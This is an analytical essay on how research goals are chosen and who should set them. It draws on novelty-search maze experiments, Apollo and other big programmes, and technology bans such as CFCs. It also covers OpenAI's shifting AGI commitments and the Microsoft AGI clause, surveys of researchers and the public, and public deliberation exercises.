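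Technological determinists go further than Collingridge, believing that technology follows its own path and that societies can only adapt. Their best evidence is how often people invent the same thing independently. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made separately. This suggests that once the ingredients of an invention are ready, one inventor's refusal to work on it won't prevent it. But somebody has to pay for the ingredients, and the theory of directed technical change gives reasons to think that prices and policy affect which ones people work on. People also decide how widely to use an invention. For example, very few people have flown on a supersonic airliner, although several countries learned to build them.

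### Reaching a goal by ignoring it

Even people who are free to pursue a goal may do worse by aiming straight at it. Lehman and Stanley (2011) demonstrated this in *Abandoning Objectives* with simulated robots that had to cross a maze. A small neural network steered each robot, using the robot's distance from nearby walls and the rough direction of the goal. A computer bred the networks by keeping those with the best scores, altering them at random and testing the results, up to 250,000 times in a run.

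Lehman and Stanley compared two ways of scoring robots. One rewarded a robot for finishing close to the goal. The other, called novelty search, ignored the goal and rewarded a robot for finishing far from where other robots had finished, measured by its average distance to the nearest of those points.

Suppose one robot is stuck in a dead end, separated by a wall from the goal two metres away, while another is on the right route and has reached a new corner twelve metres from the goal. Under the goal-based rule, the robot in the dead end scores higher, and breeding from it produces more robots that get stuck there. Under novelty search, the first robot to enter the dead end scores well, but the twentieth scores almost nothing. The robot at the new corner is then the better parent, and its descendants can go further along the route.

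As a check, Lehman and Stanley also tried giving each robot a random score. The table shows how many runs solved each maze.

| Maze | Rewarding closeness to the goal | Rewarding novelty | Random scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | – |

On the medium maze, novelty search was also about three times faster. On the hard maze, rewarding closeness was no better than scoring at random, because the only way through first leads away from the goal. Lehman and Stanley compare this to a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube in which you have to push your fingers together before you can pull them out. They got a similar result with a simulated two-legged robot, which walked an average of 4.04 metres in 15 seconds after breeding for novelty and 2.88 metres after breeding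 for distance.

In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, Stanley and Lehman extend the argument to human ambitions. Jazz and blues led to rock and roll, although nobody who played them was trying to invent it. Similarly, graphics chips designed for video games helped revive neural networks, although the engineers who designed them weren't trying to do that.

The maze result applies only partly to research policy. In a maze without outer walls, novelty search nearly always failed, because a robot could keep finishing somewhere new in the empty space outside. Research is more like the open maze, because there are endless questions that nobody has studied and nobody needs answered. Research trials are also much more expensive than maze tests. Successful novelty runs on the hard maze took about 35,000 tests on average, and no government could afford that many Moon launches.

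The goal-based rule was also unusually crude, because it measured distance in a straight line and ignored the walls. People can plan steps that don't bring them directly closer to a goal. In the 1960s, NASA practised docking spacecraft in Earth orbit, which brought no astronaut closer to the Moon but was necessary for getting there. *Objectives Are All You Need* (2023) reports that splitting an objective into parts can solve deceptive problems without any deliberate search for variety. The method judges candidates on the parts separately and in a random order, so a candidate that is good at one unusual part can survive. Lehman and Stanley had already objected that people may be unable to work out the parts of a very ambitious goal in advance.

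Novelty search still needed a check on whether each robot had reached the goal, because otherwise it would have had no stopping point. The experiment is therefore evidence against judging every step by how close it seems to the goal, but not against having a goal. This applies equally whether the goal is AGI, superhuman adaptability or human benefit. For example, a funder who ranked physicists in 1905 by their expected benefit to the public would probably have passed over Einstein.

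### Four programmes

Real programmes give more direct evidence. Two of the best-known successes and two of the best-known disappointments make a useful comparison.

| Programme | Goal | How people could tell | Spending | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo, 1961–72 | Land a person on the Moon and bring them home by the end of 1969 | Anyone could watch | $25.8 billion at the time | A landing in July 1969 and five more by 1972 |
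| Human Genome Project, 1990–2003 | Read the roughly three billion letters of human DNA by 2005 | Count the letters and the errors | About $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars | Finished two years early, except for about 8% that the methods of the time couldn't read |
| Fifth Generation, Japan, 1982–92 | Build computers for "knowledge information processing" | Measure their speed, but no test covered the whole aim | ¥54 billion, or about $417 million | Working parallel computers with little commercial use |
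| Strategic Computing Initiative, US, 1983–93 | Machine intelligence, shown in a driverless vehicle, a pilot's assistant and a naval planning system | Each system had milestones, but "intelligence" had none | About $1 billion | Advances in speech recognition and road following, but nothing close to general intelligence |

President Kennedy committed the country to reaching the Moon "before this decade is out" (quoted in CBS News' *Apollo 11*). Dreier's *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo* (2026) puts the cost up to the first landing at about $290 billion in 2025 dollars. The genome project succeeded for a small fraction of that, so a huge budget wasn't essential. The table's figure for Apollo comes from Dreier's *A new accounting for Apollo*.

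Experts still disagree about whether the Fifth Generation project failed. Its machines ran programs written as statements of logic, and according to the IPSJ Computer Museum, one had 512 processors working in parallel. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, praised the project for showing that logic could guide the design of machines and software together. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, answer complaints about the lack of commercial results by saying that the project was meant only to do basic research for the world, not to make Japan more competitive. Others counted its training of engineers as a success. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, says it employed around 100, while according to a newspaper report summarised by Watkins, it trained hundreds or perhaps thousands. If people can't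 agree afterwards what a project was for, its managers could hardly have used the goal to decide which work to stop.

DARPA started the Strategic Computing Initiative largely in response to the Japanese project. The agency's speech research, which had a shared error rate as its target, made steady progress in the same years, while "machine intelligence" was not achieved. Comparing these two efforts is more informative than comparing AI with Moon rockets, although speech recognition may have been the easier problem.

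A precise goal doesn't guarantee a useful result. Japanese engineers spent two decades developing analogue high-definition television, but when it was reaching the market in 1992, some engineers expected digital television to make it obsolete. Apollo did exactly what Kennedy had asked for but achieved little that lasted on the Moon. Grossman describes Artemis II, more than fifty years later, as an attempt to bring people back near the Moon. The genome project quickly became indispensable to biologists, but the new treatments politicians had promised came much more slowly.

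Four programmes can't prove that specific goals cause success. People can usually set a precise goal if they already know roughly how to reach it. Rocket engineers in 1961 knew far more about spaceflight than AI researchers in 1983 knew about intelligence. DARPA might have failed to produce machine intelligence however carefully it had defined the goal.

### The Moon and the ghetto

During Apollo, civil rights leaders such as Ralph Abernathy argued that the country should spend the money on poverty instead. Smithsonian Magazine's *While NASA Was Landing on the Moon* puts the 1969 poverty rate at 31.1% for African Americans and 9.5% for whites. In *The Moon and the Ghetto* (1977), the economist Richard Nelson asked why a country that could put people on the Moon couldn't provide safety, health and good schools to many of its citizens.

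*Can a Moonshot Fix Poverty After All?*, in Issues in Science and Technology, summarises his answer. The people behind Apollo largely agreed on what they wanted, had a decent idea of how to do it and could easily see what worked. They also needed only money from the public. With poverty, people disagree about the causes, the remedies and even what would count as success.

Nelson (2002), in *On the Uneven Evolution of Human Know-How*, traces much of the difference in progress between fields to how easily people can learn from experiments. Sailors discovered that lime juice prevents scurvy long before anyone knew about vitamins. They could learn this because lime juice is the same substance on every ship, anyone can take it correctly, and it works whatever else is happening on board. A teaching method is much harder to test. It may work in one school because of a gifted teacher or cooperative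 pupils, nobody can describe it exactly enough to copy it, and its full effects may take years to appear. In Nelson's view, experiments that people can learn from also build up the science behind a practice, so fields where such experiments are hard fall further behind.

With Daniel Sarewitz of Arizona State University, Nelson turned this into three rules for when research is likely to solve a social problem. According to ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes*, the technology must itself contain most of the link between cause and effect, people must be able to judge the results by criteria that few dispute, and researchers must have a standard technical core to improve. Vaccines meet all three rules, so they work even in a badly run health system, while methods of teaching children to read meet none of them very well.

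These rules don't simply separate technical problems from social ones. Nelson noted in 2002 that doctors had learned to cure Hodgkin's lymphoma and testicular cancer but not breast or prostate cancer, although all four are medical problems with plenty of demand for a cure. A problem's difficulty can also change. Education might become easier to improve if schools gave every pupil the same tutoring program, because researchers could copy the program exactly, which they have never been able to do with a good teacher. They would still have to wait years to learn whether the pupils were better off. In *The Moon and the Ghetto revisited*, Nelson (2011) still found little progress in how people educate children.

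The economist Mariana Mazzucato is more hopeful and wants governments to organise missions like Apollo around social and environmental problems. Aalborg University lists her criteria for a good mission, which include being targeted, measurable and time-limited, and encouraging bottom-up solutions. Those criteria fit the evidence from the four programmes well. But a government can't make people agree about poverty by setting a deadline, and, as Issues in Science and Technology points out, Mazzucato doesn't show what would replace the agreement behind Apollo.

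### Choosing not to build

A society can also steer technology by giving up a harmful product. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy the ozone layer that blocks ultraviolet light. The case met both conditions of Collingridge's dilemma, because chemists had thought CFCs harmless and industries already depended on them. Governments still agreed in the 1987 Montreal Protocol to cut production, and they later banned it. Countries have since phased out nearly 99% of the ozone-depleting chemicals that the treaty controls.

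The ban held because fairly few companies made CFCs and the largest of them could sell substitutes. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that refused to join, and rich members helped poorer ones pay for the change. Scientists can detect cheating by measuring CFCs in the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell.

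The United States gave up its supersonic airliner for different reasons. The government was paying most of the development cost of the Boeing 2707, so Congress could end the project in March 1971 by refusing more money. Opponents disliked the expense, the sonic booms and the possible damage to the atmosphere. Britain and France built Concorde anyway, and the Soviet Union built the Tu-144, but neither sold well enough to make Americans regret the decision. In 1973 regulators banned civil supersonic flights over American land, which removed much of the market. In June 2025, with new companies promising quieter aircraft, President Trump ordered regulators to lift the ban.

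Heritable gene editing alters the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, so that later generations inherit the change. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Other scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. A survey published in 2020 found that at least 70 countries prohibited heritable gene editing.

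These limits have mostly held, partly because few people need the technique. Most couples at risk of passing on a disease can have doctors screen their embryos instead. Researchers can also learn a great deal by editing the cells of living patients, whose children don't inherit the changes. But the equipment is cheap enough for someone to work in secret, as He Jiankui did. By 2025, American start-ups were raising money to study embryo editing.

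AI has some of the conditions that helped with CFCs. Only a few companies can train the largest models, and they depend on even fewer makers of advanced chips, so a treaty could start with these companies. But training a forbidden model would not show up in air samples, as CFC emissions do, and once someone has copied a model, destroying the original leaves the copy in use. AI has almost none of the conditions that ended the American airliner, because private investors pay for it, customers want it and governments fear that rivals will build it first. It also hasn't met the near-universal disapproval that followed He's announcement.

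In all three cases people knew exactly what they were giving up, whether it was a list of chemicals, a particular aircraft or a pregnancy with an edited embryo. A ban on AGI would first have to define AGI. Limits on computing power or specific abilities avoid that problem.

### How AGI and "benefit people" compare

A goal is most likely to be reached when people can tell whether they have reached it, trials give quick and repeatable results, much of the necessary knowledge already exists, and those who could pay for the work or block it agree on what they want. These features matter more than how noble the goal is. However, they predict only whether people will reach the goal. People may not want the result once they have it, as the Japanese television system shows.

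AGI does badly on the first feature unless a laboratory commits to one definition and one test. It does much better on trials, because researchers can change a model and often see within days whether its scores improve. This probably explains why laboratories have advanced so far with such a vague aim. It is unclear how much of the necessary knowledge exists, because current models still can't carry what they learn from one task to the next. Investors and executives agree enough to fund the work, but there is much less agreement among everyone else.

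"Benefit people" is a worse goal on every count. It has the same weaknesses as the goal of better education, on a larger scale: it has no endpoint, its effects may take decades to appear, and people disagree about who should benefit and how.

The broad goal of benefiting people can be broken into narrower goals that steer work extremely well. In 1967 the World Health Organization began an intensified campaign to eradicate smallpox. The vaccine worked in every country, the rash made cases easy to find, and no animal could carry the virus back to people. The last natural case occurred ten years later. The campaign did not require prior agreement on a theory of human welfare. A laboratory told only to benefit people, by contrast, would be in the same position as the Fifth Generation project, whose supporters could find a purpose to suit almost any result.

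## Who sets the goals of AI research

The executives of a few companies decide what the most capable AI systems should aim at, constrained by what investors will fund and customers will buy. Many researchers and members of the public seem to want something different, although few surveys have asked them about the goal itself. Nobody has held a vote on AGI comparable to the one in 1966, when the World Health Assembly, where every member country has one vote, approved the budget for the intensified smallpox campaign by two votes.

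### OpenAI's changing language

OpenAI is the best-documented case, because it has put its goal in writing several times. In the mission statement in its 2016 tax filing, which Willison found, the company said it wanted to advance "digital intelligence" for the benefit of humanity, free of any need to make money. The statement doesn't mention AGI, but OpenAI's 2018 Charter uses the term twelve times.

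In January 2025, Altman wrote, "We are now confident we know how to build AGI." In August, he told CNBC that the term wasn't very useful. In *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift*, Goldman (2025) links the retreat to the disappointing launch of GPT-5 that month and to fears that talk of AGI had raised expectations the technology couldn't meet. Eric Schmidt had predicted in April that AGI would arrive within three to five years, but by August he was urging Silicon Valley to stop fixating on superhuman AI.

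*Our principles* (Altman, 2026) mentions AGI only twice, though it is about twice as long as OpenAI's Charter. It does promise to put "truly general AI" in the hands of as many people as possible. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, points out that Altman left out the Charter's promise to stop competing with a safer project that was close to AGI. In its place, Altman expects "periods" when OpenAI will have to work with governments and other developers before going further, but he doesn't say what would trigger them. The Charter, including the promise, was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, so it is unclear whether the company considers itself bound by that promise.

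### The AGI clause

For almost seven years, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, its largest backer, gave the term "artificial general intelligence" legal force. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how the contract's terms changed.

| Date | What reaching AGI would have meant |
| --- | --- |
| July 2019 | Microsoft could sell products based only on OpenAI's "pre-AGI" technologies |
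| 2023 | The companies privately defined AGI as systems able to earn about $100 billion in profits |
| October 2025 | If an independent panel confirmed OpenAI's declaration of AGI, payments to Microsoft would end, and so would Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods |
| April 2026 | Nothing |

The 2025 version had already reduced the stakes of reaching AGI by letting Microsoft keep its rights to models and products until 2032, even after AGI (OpenAI, 2025). One day after Altman published his principles, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments would continue to 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total.

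While the clause lasted, OpenAI could gain by declaring AGI early and Microsoft by disputing it. This may have affected research. According to Goldman, Wired reported that people inside OpenAI debated whether publishing a paper on measuring AI progress would make it harder to declare AGI later. Ending the clause removed these incentives, but it also removed the only independent panel that could reject OpenAI's claim.

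When Greg Brockman welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" in September 2026, the declaration had no contractual consequences. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes him as saying that AGI had become a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

### Did the goal change?

OpenAI still seems to be pursuing AGI. If it had given up, it would probably have started training more specialised models or stopped trying to automate research, and it did neither. Fried reports that GPT-6 Astra came from OpenAI's largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 chips. The plan that Altman and Pachocki published in June 2026 still included an automated AI researcher and a "personal AGI" for everyone. According to 龙's *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, Altman said in a podcast a month later that AGI was very close.

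The research goal seems to have changed very little, but OpenAI's obligations have changed much more. Under their contract, OpenAI and Microsoft would no longer lose anything if OpenAI reached AGI, and Altman's principles don't include a promise to stand aside for a rival. OpenAI had ordinary commercial reasons for the new contract, including the freedom to sell through other cloud providers, so these changes don't prove that it wanted to escape its obligations.

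Altman may also care less about reaching AGI than about continuing past it. AI Magazine (2025) quotes him as saying that whether people declare AGI in 2026 or 2028 is "way less important" than steady, rapid progress. A goal of continued progress has no end point, so a company cannot use it to decide when it has built enough.

The July podcast also suggests that revenue forecasts influence OpenAI's plans in the short run. Altman said that in early 2025 the company feared its income wouldn't keep up with its spending on computing, so it branched out into consumer apps and media, partly to use the chips. When income grew much faster than expected, it cut these projects back and returned to selling general-purpose AI. AGI was the company's stated goal throughout, but that goal didn't determine whether the company made consumer apps.

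### Anthropic and China

Dario Amodei of Anthropic dislikes the term AGI and prefers "powerful AI". His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes this as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and able to work alone on tasks that take days or weeks. That goal is at least as ambitious as the one in OpenAI's Charter. Goldman also reports that executives at Anthropic and Google DeepMind call themselves "AGI-pilled". Some take this to mean that AGI is imminent, while others take it to mean only that models will keep improving. So a company's choice of words is weak evidence of how its goal differs from its rivals'.

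China's government emphasises the adoption of AI. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published an "AI Plus" plan to spread AI through science, industry, consumer goods, public services and government. The plan calls for new smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Officials can measure adoption far more easily than they can recognise AGI, but adoption can rise without making anyone better off, for example if factories install agents only to satisfy inspectors.

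The Chinese government promotes applications of AI, but some of the country's leading laboratories pursue much the same goal as their American rivals. The founder of DeepSeek has called AGI his company's destination, and the chief executive of Alibaba said in 2025 that AGI was only a step towards superintelligence.

### What AI researchers want

Critics of the AGI goal often cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society (AAAI, 2025). The society reported that 77% of respondents put designing AI systems with "an acceptable risk-benefit profile" ahead of "the direct pursuit of AGI", while 23% chose AGI. The survey covered 17 topics and received 475 responses. About two-thirds of the respondents worked mainly in universities and 19% in companies, and just over half were in North America.

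The 77% is probably not a share of all 475 respondents, because they chose which topics to answer. About 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on robots and other physical AI. If a similar share answered the AGI questions, the figure comes from about 150 to 260 people. Sampling error alone could then shift it by five to seven percentage points, and people with strong views about AGI may have been more likely to answer.

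A larger problem is that the two options respondents chose between don't exclude each other. Hardly anyone would argue for an unacceptable balance of risks and benefits, and OpenAI could say that it pursues AGI with an acceptable one. The result suggests that most respondents would put limits on the pursuit of AGI, but it doesn't show how much AGI research they want.

The same answers to the society's question could reflect very different views on how much research money AGI should get. If everyone in the 77% would give AGI 45% of the money and everyone in the 23% would give it all of the money, the average would be 58%. If the 77% would give it nothing and the 23% would give it 55%, the average would be 13%. Asking people to divide 100 points among several goals would have been much more informative.

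In the same survey, 82% of the researchers thought AGI should be publicly owned if private companies developed it, which few companies would accept. But 70% opposed halting AGI research until full safety and control mechanisms were in place. Most wanted different conditions for AGI research rather than a halt.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger survey. The team emailed 99,516 people who had recently written papers on AI and related subjects, and analysed 4,260 responses from at least 92 countries. The reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey, but the analysed responses came from only 4.3% of those invited. Of the respondents, 77% worked in universities or research organisations.

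Fifty-one percent of respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24% disagreed and the rest did neither. O'Donovan and colleagues deliberately did not define AGI, so respondents may have had quite different systems in mind. Researchers who thought AGI inevitable were much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, although believing something is inevitable is different from wanting it. According to Tech Brew (2025), four in ten respondents opposed the fastest possible development and 29% supported it.

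A majority of respondents to O'Donovan and colleagues' survey thought the technology industry plays too big a role in setting priorities for AI research. When asked how government funding for AI should change, respondents clearly favoured healthcare and education and were much less enthusiastic about military uses. AGI wasn't one of the options, so the survey doesn't show where they would have ranked it.

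O'Donovan and colleagues collected their responses in June and July 2024, and AAAI published its report in March 2025. In that report, 76% of respondents thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. General models have since solved famous problems in mathematics, so many of the same people might answer differently now.

An earlier and smaller survey in 2023 mainly collected predictions from 2,778 AI researchers, such as when machines would reach various abilities and how likely AI was to cause human extinction. O'Donovan and colleagues object that this treats researchers as fortune-tellers and hides how uncertain they are. Forecasts are useful for planning, but they don't show whether researchers want AGI, since a researcher can expect it in ten years and still wish that nobody would build it.

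### What the public wants

The Future of Life Institute (2025) surveyed 2,000 American adults around the time it published its Statement on Superintelligence. It asked about "expert-level" AI, which is close to what most people mean by AGI, and "superhuman" AI. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers could prove it safe. At least a third must have supported both. Those answers could be consistent if people wanted a pause first and slow development afterwards, but some may have agreed with anything that sounded careful.

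The Future of Life Institute also reports that two-thirds of respondents thought advanced AI was likely to cause "significant harm to humanity" if companies developed it without proper safeguards. That condition accounts for much of the result, since most people would probably expect harm from aircraft or medicines that lacked safeguards, and still want both. The institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, so it had an interest in the result, though other pollsters have also found broad support for caution.

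Small differences in wording can change poll results substantially. In 2023 polls, American support for a pause in AI research or development ranged from 51% to 69%. The higher figure came from a question about a six-month pause, and the lower one from a question designed to be more neutral. A majority supported a pause either way, but a politician could not have learned much from these polls about whether that majority was narrow or overwhelming.

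Researchers are more optimistic than the public, but they worry about many of the same things. O'Donovan and colleagues compared their results with a 2023 survey by Britain's statistics office. Twenty-eight percent of the British public thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits, against 9% of researchers. Both groups chose the same three harms most often: disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. Only 3% of researchers named human extinction or a similar disaster as their greatest worry. A research agenda based on these answers would probably put more effort into detecting fraud than either OpenAI or the people who fear superintelligence do.

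But polls are a poor substitute for such an agenda. Most pollsters ask how fast AI should develop, which doesn't reveal what people want from it. Someone who answers "slower" may want fewer chatbots, safer chatbots, or time to find a new job before the same chatbots arrive. Respondents also don't have to weigh any trade-offs. It might be more useful to ask whether they would accept a two-year delay in new medicines in return for a given reduction in the risk of a disaster, but few people could give a considered answer over the phone.

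### Who should decide

Researchers have the best claim to choose methods, because they know what others have tried and what might work next. Polanyi thought they should choose the problems too. But knowing how to train a model doesn't help anyone decide whether cheaper office work matters more than a better malaria drug. Researchers also differ from the people their work affects. Of O'Donovan's respondents, 81% were men, and women were about twice as likely as men to name bias as their greatest worry. This supports the ICML critics' call to include more people, because a different mix of researchers would probably choose somewhat different problems.

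Leaving the choice of goals to markets avoids the need for agreement. People show what they want by paying for it, and a company that guesses wrong soon loses money. This works well for deciding whether to build a better translator, but badly when a product harms people who neither buy nor sell it. A buyer and seller will make a sale worth $100 to them together even if it costs a stranger $150. If a company lost control of AGI, everyone on Earth would be in the stranger's position.

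Elected governments can act on behalf of those strangers. They can tax or forbid a product, or pay for research that has no customers, and voters can remove them. But people vote on dozens of issues at once, so an election gives a government very little guidance about AI. Direct votes on research would count weak preferences the same as strong ones. If 51 of 100 voters slightly preferred better office software and the other 49 urgently needed a new treatment, the software would be funded. A national government also answers only to its own voters, although the risks of AGI cross borders. In the Future of Life Institute's poll of Americans, international bodies were among the top answers to who should decide how advanced AI develops.

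Public deliberation gives a small group of ordinary people time to hear evidence, question experts and argue before they recommend anything. It comes closest in practice to Kitcher's ideal conversation, and it addresses the ignorance and haste that make polls hard to use. But its recommendations have limited authority, because nobody elected the participants and the organisers choose the question, the experts and often the range of possible answers.

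These four claims conflict less when they concern different decisions. A laboratory doesn't need the public's permission to test a new kind of memory, and customers can decide which assistant they prefer. The case for public control is strongest where people who had no part in a decision would suffer much of the harm, as with building systems that could escape control or replace most workers. It is weaker for the many research choices that mostly affect the laboratory and its customers.

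Altman accepts at least part of this. He writes in his principles that key decisions about AI should be made through "democratic processes and with egalitarian principles", not by laboratories alone. He doesn't name the decisions or the process. Making AGI the goal seems to be a key decision, and OpenAI made it without a democratic process.

### Two attempts to ask people

In 2023 Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to help write a constitution for a chatbot, meaning a list of principles that developers use to train a model's behaviour. The participants were broadly representative in age, sex, income and region. They used the website Polis to vote on short statements about how an AI should behave, and could add their own. Polis groups people who vote alike, so the organisers could see which statements were popular in every group.

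The participants wrote more than 1,100 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Anthropic's researchers merged similar statements and turned the most popular ones into a constitution. About half of its ideas were also in the constitution the company had written, but the public's version put more emphasis on impartiality and on making AI accessible to people with disabilities. The researchers then trained one small model on each constitution. The two models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the one trained on the public's version showed less bias across nine social categories.

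The exercise had a small effect on a product. When Anthropic released its Claude 3 models in March 2024, it said it had added a principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to their constitution. The participants had some influence on how a model should behave, but nobody asked them whether Anthropic should build more powerful models or what those models should be for. They also voted on the statements without discussing them, so the exercise was closer to a very good poll than to a deliberation.

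A Belgian panel came closer to the ideal. In early 2024, while Belgium held the rotating presidency of the Council of the European Union, 60 people chosen by lot met over three weekends to discuss AI with experts and with one another. They gave their recommendations to the government in the spring. But the European Parliament had approved the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, in March, before the panel's last meeting, so the recommendations came too late to change the text.

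A panel could influence the goal of AI research only if it met before a company or government committed its money, and if whoever controlled the budget promised to answer each recommendation publicly. A research council could try this quite cheaply with one year's AI grants. The council could ask the panel how to divide the money among several goals, including general AI, and publish its reasons wherever it chose a different division.
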